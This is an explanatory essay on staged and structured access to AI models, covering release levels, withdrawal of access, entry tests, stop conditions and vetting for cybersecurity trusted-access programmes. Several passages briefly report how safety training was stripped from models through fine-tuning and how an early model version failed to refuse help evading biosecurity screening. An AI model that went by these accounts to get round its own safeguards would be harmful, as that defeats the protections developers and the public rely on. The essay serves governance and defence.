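# Staged access to AI models: how to keep a release reversible, and when that stops protecting anyone

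## What a release exposes and what can be taken back

Staged access means opening a new AI model to users in steps, each of which the developer can halt before taking the next. A company might let its own staff use a model first, then a few outside testers, then paying customers, and might eventually publish the model itself for anyone to download. Nobody can foresee everything people will do with a capable model, but a developer that widens access slowly can watch what happens and change course, to an extent that depends on what it has already handed over.

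A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists for practical purposes of its weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

Developers let outsiders use a model in two main ways. The first is to keep the weights on servers they own or rent and accept requests over the internet, through either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. The model runs on the server, and users receive only its answers. A model available only this way is called closed. The second is to publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI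 Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert advisers, notes that most come without the training code and data.

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse further requests, suspend an account, add a filter for all users at once, or switch the model off. Someone who publishes weights can do none of this to downloaded copies, which run on other people's machines. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete the files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deletion is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The publisher can issue a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. The original safeguards don't hold for long either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)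 cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing.

OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells API access and gains from this comparison, but it said much the same about its own open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that if attackers retrained the models after release, OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access.

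Cost puts some limit on who can use published weights. High costs slow a model's spread but give its publisher no control over it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what is available from what people can use, and estimates that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least $200,000 of graphics processors. Renting is often easier, and small models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

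### Four parts of exposure

Exposure is everything a release makes available to others: future requests, customised versions, copies of the weights, and outputs that people have already used. Withdrawal, meaning ending access that a developer has already granted, works very differently on each.

A provider can easily stop a closed model from answering future requests. For example, OpenAI's public list of retirements shows that o3, an April 2025 model, will leave the API on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so a retired model can continue to serve a few customers. Offering that capacity is a commercial choice, and the provider could refuse.

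Users can customise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. If this happens on the provider's servers, the user can use the modified model but never receives its weights, and the provider can shut it down along with the original. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, for example, fine-tuned versions stop working when their base model does. If the user fine-tunes a downloaded model instead, the new version is on a machine the provider doesn't control.

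Withdrawing a model does not remove copies of the weights that other people already have. Outsiders have copies of a closed model's weights only if someone has stolen or leaked them, but the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot even count the copies.

Under both kinds of release, a model's outputs remain after access is withdrawn. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, how he found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, using only the o3 API. He had been testing whether o3 could rediscover a different flaw that he had found by hand. He ran the same query 100 times on about 12,000 lines of code and found a report of the new flaw among the results. Reading it, he also realised that the fix he had proposed for the earlier flaw was inadequate.

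If OpenAI had closed Heelan's account that evening, he and anyone he had told would still have known about the flaw. Retiring o3 doesn't remove that knowledge either. Heelan published his discovery and Linux received a fix, which removes the danger on machines that install it. A malicious finder could have kept the report secret and exploited the flaw, and OpenAI could not then have taken the knowledge back.

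A user can also use a model's outputs to build something close to a copy of it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. A user who has collected enough answers to do this still has them after their account is closed.

### GPT-2 and release by size

The phrase "staged release" came into use in AI with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and it published a much smaller version instead. In a May update, it named the approach and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time".

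The family's four models differed in their number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights). OpenAI published the 124-million version in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger models generally wrote more reliably coherent text and so carried more risk, and that each small release gave OpenAI time to study misuse before deciding on the next. Four research organisations worked with the larger versions before the public had them, under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

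OpenAI considered its partners' results in its final decision. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model to 6.72 and 6.91 for the two largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that fine-tuning could turn GPT-2 into a source of extremist propaganda. However, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, although it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

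GPT-2's staged release was reversible only in that OpenAI could stop before the next stage. It could not recall the models it had already released, because all four stages, from the small model in February to the largest in November, put weights on the internet. In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding from a partner, could still change its plans for the largest.

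The option to withhold GPT-2 became less useful as other people built similar models. OpenAI had conceded from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November other organisations had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI went ahead with the last stage of its release partly to give the field a complete test case. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could replicate the model even if OpenAI withheld it.

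Some AI researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported at the time. The lack of visible misuse does not show who was right, since it could mean either that the delay helped or that the model was never dangerous.

### GPT-3 and the move to an API

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and released it to the public through an API in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway. OpenAI also could not predict what people would build, so it felt it was safer to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish a model whose "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

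OpenAI began GPT-3's release with a private test for approved customers. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed what it did, how risky and open-ended it was, and who would use it. OpenAI also promised to cut off access for uses such as harassment, spam and covert political campaigning. With GPT-2, its only control had been to delay releasing the next size. Now it could remove a customer after admitting them, and customers used the full-sized model from the start.

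Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and gave it a theory in *Structured Access*. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. To do so, the developer must limit how people use the model and also how far they can alter or reproduce it, because a user who can retrain the model can remove any built-in limits on its use.

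Shevlane gives three reasons not to rely on partial disclosure. A developer cannot take back information it has shared, which is serious when the effects of a technology are hard to forecast. Recipients can pass the information on. And technical know-how does not divide neatly into harmless and harmful parts, so users end up with either too little to do anything or enough to do everything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute online and had the whole system. Shevlane classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure and GPT-3 as an early case of structured access.

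One objection to structured access is that it lets the developer decide who may use a powerful technology, often with a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but somebody would have to build the institutions to do this, and OpenAI made its own decisions about GPT-3 customers. Shevlane also makes the good point that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model freely but gives them no say over how others use it.

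### Levels of release

By 2023 developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options in six levels. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. The examples in the table below are Solaiman's; the right-hand column applies the distinction between servers and copies to each level.

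| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing is out |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | GPT-2 | Depends on whether a stage includes weights |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney | All future use |
| API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | All future use, including hosted custom versions |
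| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Future downloads from its own site |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM | Future downloads from its own site |

The biggest difference is between API and downloadable access. Screening people before they download does not remove that difference because, as Solaiman notes, an approved user can send the weights to someone else. The staged level fits awkwardly among the others because it describes moving from one level of access to another over time. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to move from hosted use to published weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted use began.

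### What "staged" came to mean

Once the leading models stayed on their developers' servers, "staged release" gradually came to refer to who gets access and when, rather than to model size. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) already used the term for early access by selected people, and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as release to progressively larger groups. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's practice, which may begin with internal testing, then move to trusted outsiders and then to a small share of users. Google sometimes phases in countries and languages as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders in its *Changelog*.

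A third usage appears in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), where an interviewee described staging as increasing openness, from research papers to an API and finally to the weights. The three usages differ in what a developer can undo. If the stages are groups of users on an API, the developer can return to an earlier stage and stop further use by the people it had admitted. If they are degrees of openness, it can go back until it releases the weights. If they are model sizes with published weights, as with GPT-2, it can only withhold the sizes it hasn't yet released.

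A developer that stages access has to work out how to stay able to withdraw as much as possible of what it exposes, through its choice of stages, checks on users, protection against copying and preparation for a shutdown. It also has to consider whether withdrawal still protects anyone once people can get the same capability elsewhere. This second question arose in 2019 with GPT-2, which students could rebuild, and even leading models now have only a short lead. In August 2026 Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had found the best open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. After that time, a provider can still cut off a hacker's account, but the hacker may be able to download a model that does the same job.

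## Choosing the stages of access

At each step of a staged release, a developer decides how many people to admit and how much they can do with the model. It can add API customers without letting any of them do more, or let a few researchers study the model's inner workings long before the public has access. The table below orders seven possible stages mainly by how much users can do, because this affects what the developer can later undo more than the number of users does. A developer can skip stages, run several at once or stay at one permanently.

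| Stage | What users can do | What the provider can still see and change | How fast access can end | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff run and test the model, often with safeguards off | Requests, accounts, safeguards and the weights themselves | At once | What staff learned, and any copy an insider made |
| API for vetted partners | Chosen organisations send requests, sometimes with fewer restrictions | Requests (as far as privacy terms allow), accounts, filters and the model version | Minutes | Outputs, and whatever partners built with them |
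| Monitored general API | Anyone who can open an account sends requests | The same, but across more accounts than staff can review by hand | Minutes for one account; a full shutdown cuts off every customer | Outputs in many hands, perhaps enough to train another model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users retrain the model on their own data | Training data, custom versions and the requests sent to them | Minutes, including for custom versions | Outputs, the users' training data and their knowledge of what worked |
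| Supervised access to internals | Researchers observe or alter the model's calculations on the provider's servers | Each operation, and which measurements leave the servers | At once, or automatically on a set date | Findings, and measurements that may reveal parts of the model |
| Weights under licence to named recipients | Recipients run, change and copy the model on their own machines | Only what recipients report or let the provider inspect | New downloads at once; existing copies only if recipients delete them | Every copy that somebody keeps or passes on |
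| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware can do the same | Nothing on other people's machines | New downloads from the provider's site at once; existing copies never | All copies and all modified versions |

The times in the table start when the provider decides to act. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a guide to the company's restricted biology models, a change to a user's permissions can take up to five minutes. The provider may take much longer to notice that a user is a problem.

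### Where reversibility ends

In the first five stages, the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. At the sixth, someone else gets a copy that the provider cannot switch off, so the release is no longer reversible, even if the recipient is a single vetted laboratory and the public release is a year away. The recipient can run the model unobserved, remove its safeguards and pass it on, though the provider can still take the recipient to court.

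A contract still gives some protection. A university laboratory will probably delete its copy if the developer asks, and a few careful recipients expose a model much less than a public download page does. However, the risk grows with each recipient. To take an invented figure, suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief or a careless employee. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one recipient and 33% for twenty. A single leak can end the developer's control over access, because whoever gets the file can post it for everyone. A lost API password is easier to contain because the provider can cancel it.

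Some proposals for tiered access blur the boundary between hosted access and downloads. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts models into three tiers and suggests either hosted access or gated downloads (which require approval) for the upper part of the middle tier. It lists monitoring and revocation as controls that survive "where gated". Of the two options, only hosting preserves these controls, because the developer can't monitor the use of a copy or revoke access to it once someone has downloaded it.

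Licence terms do not ensure that people who have a model's weights will use them as agreed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military work, although the licence prohibited it. Because Meta had published the weights, it had less leverage over users than a developer that shared them with twenty named recipients would have. But that developer would still depend on the recipients to follow the licence.

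### What users can do without the weights

A developer loses the most control when someone else gets the first copy of a model's weights, so it has good reason to see how much it can offer before then. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 proposal from Thinking Machines, places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API use and open weights. The company's own service, Tinker, lets users supply their data, training procedure and loss function (the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training). Thinking Machines argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. The company has an interest in the argument because it sells the service, but customisation is clearly useful to defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model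 to find and repair software flaws.

Hosted fine-tuning also makes more misuse possible than plain API access. *MAIAM* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed the safety training of GPT-4, a closed model, through its fine-tuning service, and Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A provider therefore can't rely on screening the training data for harmful examples, and should also test each custom version before anyone uses it. If a bad version gets through, the provider can at least delete it. The blog post *Staged release* tentatively recommends launching the most capable models without fine-tuning and using the narrow release to find problems first.

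Some research needs access to a model's internals. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers to find the minimum access each field requires. People who evaluate what a model can do mostly need to send it many requests, and ideally to fine-tune it. Alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as intended, depends heavily on fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers, needs the most access because researchers inspect and alter both the weights and the activations, the values the model computes while it handles a request.

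Bucknall and Trager recommended an API for researchers that would offer fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word the model chooses, details of how the developer built the model, and related models of different sizes. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. The most trusted researchers would get the more sensitive features, and a board independent of the developer's research could decide who qualified. Bucknall and Trager left out access to the model's internals because the internals were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. They also warned that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately work out the weights, so supervised access to internals is reversible only if the provider also limits the measurements that researchers take away.

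A little over two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) were more willing to give outside evaluators access to a model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they argue that evaluators can study the internals through an API, or on the developer's premises, without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Accounts that expire automatically, narrow permissions and a log of every operation would reduce the risk of a leak.

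Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach that would allow more access, with open weights for most models. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. They also suggest sandboxes where researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

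Bucknall and Trager offer the better starting point for a developer that wants to remain able to withdraw access. They propose giving each research project only the access it needs, so researchers would be offered a sandbox before a download. Limiting access can prevent useful research. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access, and Thinking Machines says that people know how easily a model's refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights directly. Supervised access could now support more of that work, if providers pay for the necessary staff and security.

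### Widening access as evidence allows

Thinking Machines proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Vetted defenders would use the model through an API first, as they did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They could then fine-tune it to build defensive tools, while vetted safety researchers studied its internals. The public would get monitored access before the company considered publishing the weights, so that it could see patterns of misuse while it still controlled access. The sequence does not have to end in open weights, but a model that is too risky to publish today may become safer to publish later if defences improve.

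The proposal is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should pause a release, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It promises a more detailed framework that will include stop conditions. Until that exists, two of its employees could disagree about whether the same test results justify proceeding, and both be following the policy. The company also wants stages to move quickly, so that what defenders learn is still relevant, but good evidence often takes months to collect.

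European rules have a similar gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the code's examples of safety measures include starting with API access for registered users and widening it after successful monitoring. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) states that companies must judge whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed. A company could meet this requirement with either a strict or a lax definition of "acceptable".

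OpenAI has set a precedent for handling uncertainty about a model's risk. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached this level but applied the stronger safeguards anyway. *MAIAM* suggests a similar rule, under which a model not yet shown to be safe can go provisionally into the next tier up. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to widen access, which seems right when the next step may be irreversible.

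### Entry tests and stop conditions

A developer needs an entry test and a stop condition for each stage. The entry test specifies the result the developer must have before opening the stage. The stop condition is an observation, written down beforehand, that would make the developer freeze the stage or return to an earlier one.

The test for entering each stage should use the model in the worst form its new users could create. Before a general API release, skilled testers should attack the model with its filters on. Before hosted fine-tuning, they should try to train away its refusals. Before transferring weights, the developer should assume the safeguards are gone and measure what the model can do without them, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models.

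A recent case shows how much the version matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model, including whether it would refuse to help people evade screening. Every version with full safeguards refused, but an early version without the separate biology filters rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The filters would have protected a general API release from this weakness, but not a release of weights, because recipients could have run the model without the filters.

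SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report, and OpenAI provided the versions it was considering for launch with only a week left. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With so little time, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Giving them more time would delay the release, and the model might change in the meantime, so the developer should also repeat the most important tests on the version it launches.

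A stage only delays the next one unless the developer has stated a stop condition, meaning a finding that would keep it from moving on. The delay can still give people time to prepare defences, but then the developer should describe it as preparation time and choose its length accordingly. Writing the stop condition down early also helps, because stopping becomes harder once customers have built products on the model and the company has announced the next launch.

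The absence of observed misuse is a weak reason to proceed unless the developer could have detected misuse. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2 because it could not monitor downloaded copies. With an API, a provider can test its monitoring by having staff pose as malicious users and counting how many its reviewers catch. If the reviewers miss most of them, a month without detected misuse on the real service is little evidence that none occurred.

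Someone must also have the authority to halt a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the safeguards for a release. Governments can also intervene. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The wider launch followed in July, along with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). *MAIAM* prefers independent evaluators because developers act quickly but without an outside check, while regulators have authority but tend to be slow. In an emergency on a live service, the developer's own staff will usually be fastest. A reasonable arrangement would let any of several people halt a stage and require a group that includes an outsider to restart it. However, none of these people can stop a recipient who already has the weights from using the model.

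*Staged release* argues that staging seems superfluous if a company measures dangerous capabilities well, leaves a safety margin and blocks misuse, particularly when a new model is only slightly better than the last. But it adds that no company does all of these things very well, and that staging will matter more when small gains could enable catastrophic misuse. That point is at least closer now that OpenAI treats its leading models as High in biology. The SecureBio result also shows that a developer's own checks can miss a serious weakness.

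### What people can actually use

The table of stages describes what a developer makes available, which may differ considerably from what people can use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues argue that access also depends on money, technical skill and how well a model suits the task. Few researchers can afford to run a very large open-weight model, while a free chat page lets someone with almost no technical knowledge use a closed one. The closed model might therefore reach more malicious people in its first month, even though its stage in the table is more restricted.

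This is a good objection to treating the stages as a scale of danger. It does not change the point at which a release becomes irreversible, because a copy that few people can afford to run today will still exist when hardware is cheaper. Compression also lowers the price. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate of $200,000 for running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is for a version at half its original numerical precision. Without that compression, the processors cost at least $300,000.

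A developer should treat a price cut, a higher usage limit, a simpler interface or a new connection to outside tools as wider access, and repeat the relevant entry test before making the change. It should also check that the people a stage is meant for can use the model. If a hospital's security team has an account but no budget or trained staff, the defenders' stage will produce few defences and little evidence.

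### A biology model on the ladder

OpenAI has staged access to its GPT-Rosalind models, which have strong biology skills. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the first model went to selected customers in April, including Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September. OpenAI now runs two tiers, Discovery for everyday work and Research for frontier biology, and an organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research. OpenAI has widened access by admitting more organisations, but has not released the weights.

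OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and that it relies mainly on vetting users rather than on automated filters, which it does not use to block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on being able to withdraw access. It may restrict or revoke access if use no longer fits the approved purpose, if a customer fails to maintain its access controls, or if the group of users changes materially. These are real stop conditions, but OpenAI judges when a problem is serious enough to act on.

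The same card reports six biology tests but gives a level of concern for only two. In one, the model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target. OpenAI set the level of concern at 50%, and the model scored 3%. The other compares the model's DNA designs with those of a freely available program. OpenAI set the level at an 80% win rate, and the model reached 14%. Setting a level of concern in advance lets a developer base a decision on the result. Tests without one provide information but cannot by themselves stop a release.

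Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes neither of the two tests with thresholds and adds four new ones. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models had designed proteins that showed evidence of binding in the laboratory. A developer staging access over a year would have to replace some of its entry tests partway through. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a promising kind of test, in which the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that academics have not yet published, so it is unlikely to have seen them in training.

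Suppose a developer has a general model that is about as good as a specialist at working out why laboratory experiments fail. The tests and limits below are illustrative, and a real developer would set them with biologists.

| Stage | Entry test | Stop condition and response |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company restricts and logs access to the weights | Tests show far greater capability than expected: only the testing team keeps access |
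| API for vetted partners | Outside biologists have tested a version without safeguards; each partner can name its users and remove them | A partner cannot explain suspicious use within a day: suspend it and admit no new partners |
| Monitored general API | With safeguards on, novices plan harmful work no better than novices using a search engine; reviewers catch at least 19 of 20 staff posing as malicious users | Someone finds a way round the safeguards that staff cannot close in 48 hours: block advanced biology for unvetted users |
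| Hosted fine-tuning | Testers fail to produce a custom version that both gives blocked help and passes the safety check | One such version appears: pause training and recheck every custom version |
| Supervised access to internals | Testers fail to rebuild a useful part of the model from the measurements that researchers may take away | A researcher exceeds the limit on measurements: end the session and tighten the limit for everyone |
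| Weights under licence | With safeguards removed and extra biology training, the model gives no material help beyond what people can already get | Before transfer, any contrary result: do not send the weights. After transfer: refuse new recipients and updates |
| Open weights | The same result again, from outside testers using current methods | Before publication, any contrary result: do not publish. After publication: warn others and improve defences |

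The model in this example would probably reach supervised access to internals. It can rescue failed experiments, which is the skill a novice lacks, so it would probably fail the test for licensed weights. The developer could still let approved laboratories use that skill on its own servers.

Licensed weights should have to pass as strict a test as open weights because a single leak can make them public. A developer might still make an exception, for instance for a government biodefence laboratory that cannot send secret data to a company's servers and has better security than the company does. The developer should then weigh the chance of a leak against the benefits, and assume it could never get the copy back.

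## Checking who is admitted

Several of these stages are open only to people the developer has approved, so the developer must be able to tell a hospital's security team from someone pretending to be one. Banks have a similar problem, so they check who a customer is before opening an account, ask what the account is for, and watch for suspicious payments afterwards. They call this "know your customer" (KYC), and AI companies have borrowed the name and much of the method.

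OpenAI began with light checks. In 2025, Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that the company used the identity-checking firm Persona to screen new accounts against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. Such screening can keep out a known offender, but it provides no information about what everyone else plans to do.

AI companies now check users much more thoroughly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, so the testers need a model that will attack software. A provider that applies the same safeguards to everyone has to either help both attackers and defenders or refuse both. Trusted-access programmes avoid this choice by giving vetted users capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else.

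### From application to removal

The provider first checks the applicant's identity. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the rulebook for trusted access to its Claude models, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and sometimes for a live selfie. These checks link the account to a person, although a criminal with a stolen passport or a paid stand-in may still get through.

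If the applicant represents an organisation, the provider also checks that the organisation exists and that the applicant can act for it. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator of the organisation's account may apply. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

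The provider then checks the customer's purpose, which is harder to verify because no one certifies intentions. A written statement of purpose is still useful because the provider can later compare it with what the customer does. It can also have legal force. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access, customers guarantee that their answers are true and must report any material change. A false answer is a breach of contract, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply.

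The provider then unlocks only what the purpose requires. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users but keeps the ones for biology. At OpenAI, an administrator must switch the access on for particular staff or projects after approval, and on newer models the user must also turn it on for the request. An approved engineer writing an ordinary web page therefore still works under the standard safeguards.

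After admission, the provider monitors use. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, and people review the flags. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that also sells access to Claude, does not yet support this human review, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to exempt organisations.

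Approvals also need renewing, because employees change jobs and companies change owners. OpenAI can demand new documents at any time, and it gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key. A fixed expiry date for every approval would be a stronger check, because without one a provider may not notice that an approved tester left the security industry a year ago.

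Finally, the provider can remove a user. OpenAI may suspend or end trusted access without a refund, at its sole discretion. Individuals who lose it because of weak account security keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI makes them fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through another review.

### The programmes compared

OpenAI introduced trusted access for cybersecurity when its leading coding model was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed the most permissive models, and automated monitoring of all users. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing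 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans for wider access, and the company introduced three tiers in October.

Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, used vetting for a shorter time. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that the company would first share its GLM-5.3 model with selected partners, publish it about two weeks later, and reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

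| Programme and tier | Who qualifies | What approval unlocks | What ends access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest | False information, sharing access, misuse or OpenAI's discretion; for individuals, also weak account security or a lapsed plan |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval | False information, sharing access, misuse or OpenAI's discretion |
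| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real | Breaking Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations with offensive testing teams; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools | As for Defense Access; exceeding the user limit also suspends access |
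| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems and research on the most severe techniques | As for Red Team Access |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Selected partners at first; verified users for sensitive functions | Access before the public release, and the sensitive functions | Nothing, for anyone who has downloaded the weights |

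OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they hold back from individuals. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's Mythos with safeguards set for defensive work. A researcher with Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, only with the same safeguards as the public. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company launched a model of that name on 5 November for finding and fixing exploitable flaws. OpenAI is stricter still with this model. Even a company in the Red tier must apply for it separately and tell OpenAI which internet addresses its requests will come from.

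Anthropic's evidence rules for offensive testers are unusually specific. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. This seems a good design, because accepting only expensive accreditations would exclude many competent small firms.

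Z.ai has published much less about its rules. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that reproduces the application form, invites organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, which would cover a large part of the industry. Z.ai's own user guide, *GLM-5.3*, offers the model to every subscriber to its coding plan and describes no vetting procedure. The weights are now public too, and their download page, also titled *GLM-5.3*, records about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many of these may be repeat downloads, but none required proof of identity. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

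### Removing one user, or one kind of user

If a provider knows only an email address, a malicious user whose account it closes can open another within minutes. If it has checked a passport and a company registration, it can refuse the same person and company when they return. Verification therefore keeps some people out and makes the withdrawal of access more lasting.

Checking who is admitted also lets a provider withdraw access more precisely. Anthropic's larger customers assign trusted access to particular groups of staff, so the provider or the customer can cut off one team without affecting the others. If a certification body turned out to be selling fake certificates, a provider that had recorded which certificate each applicant used could suspend everyone who had relied on that body.

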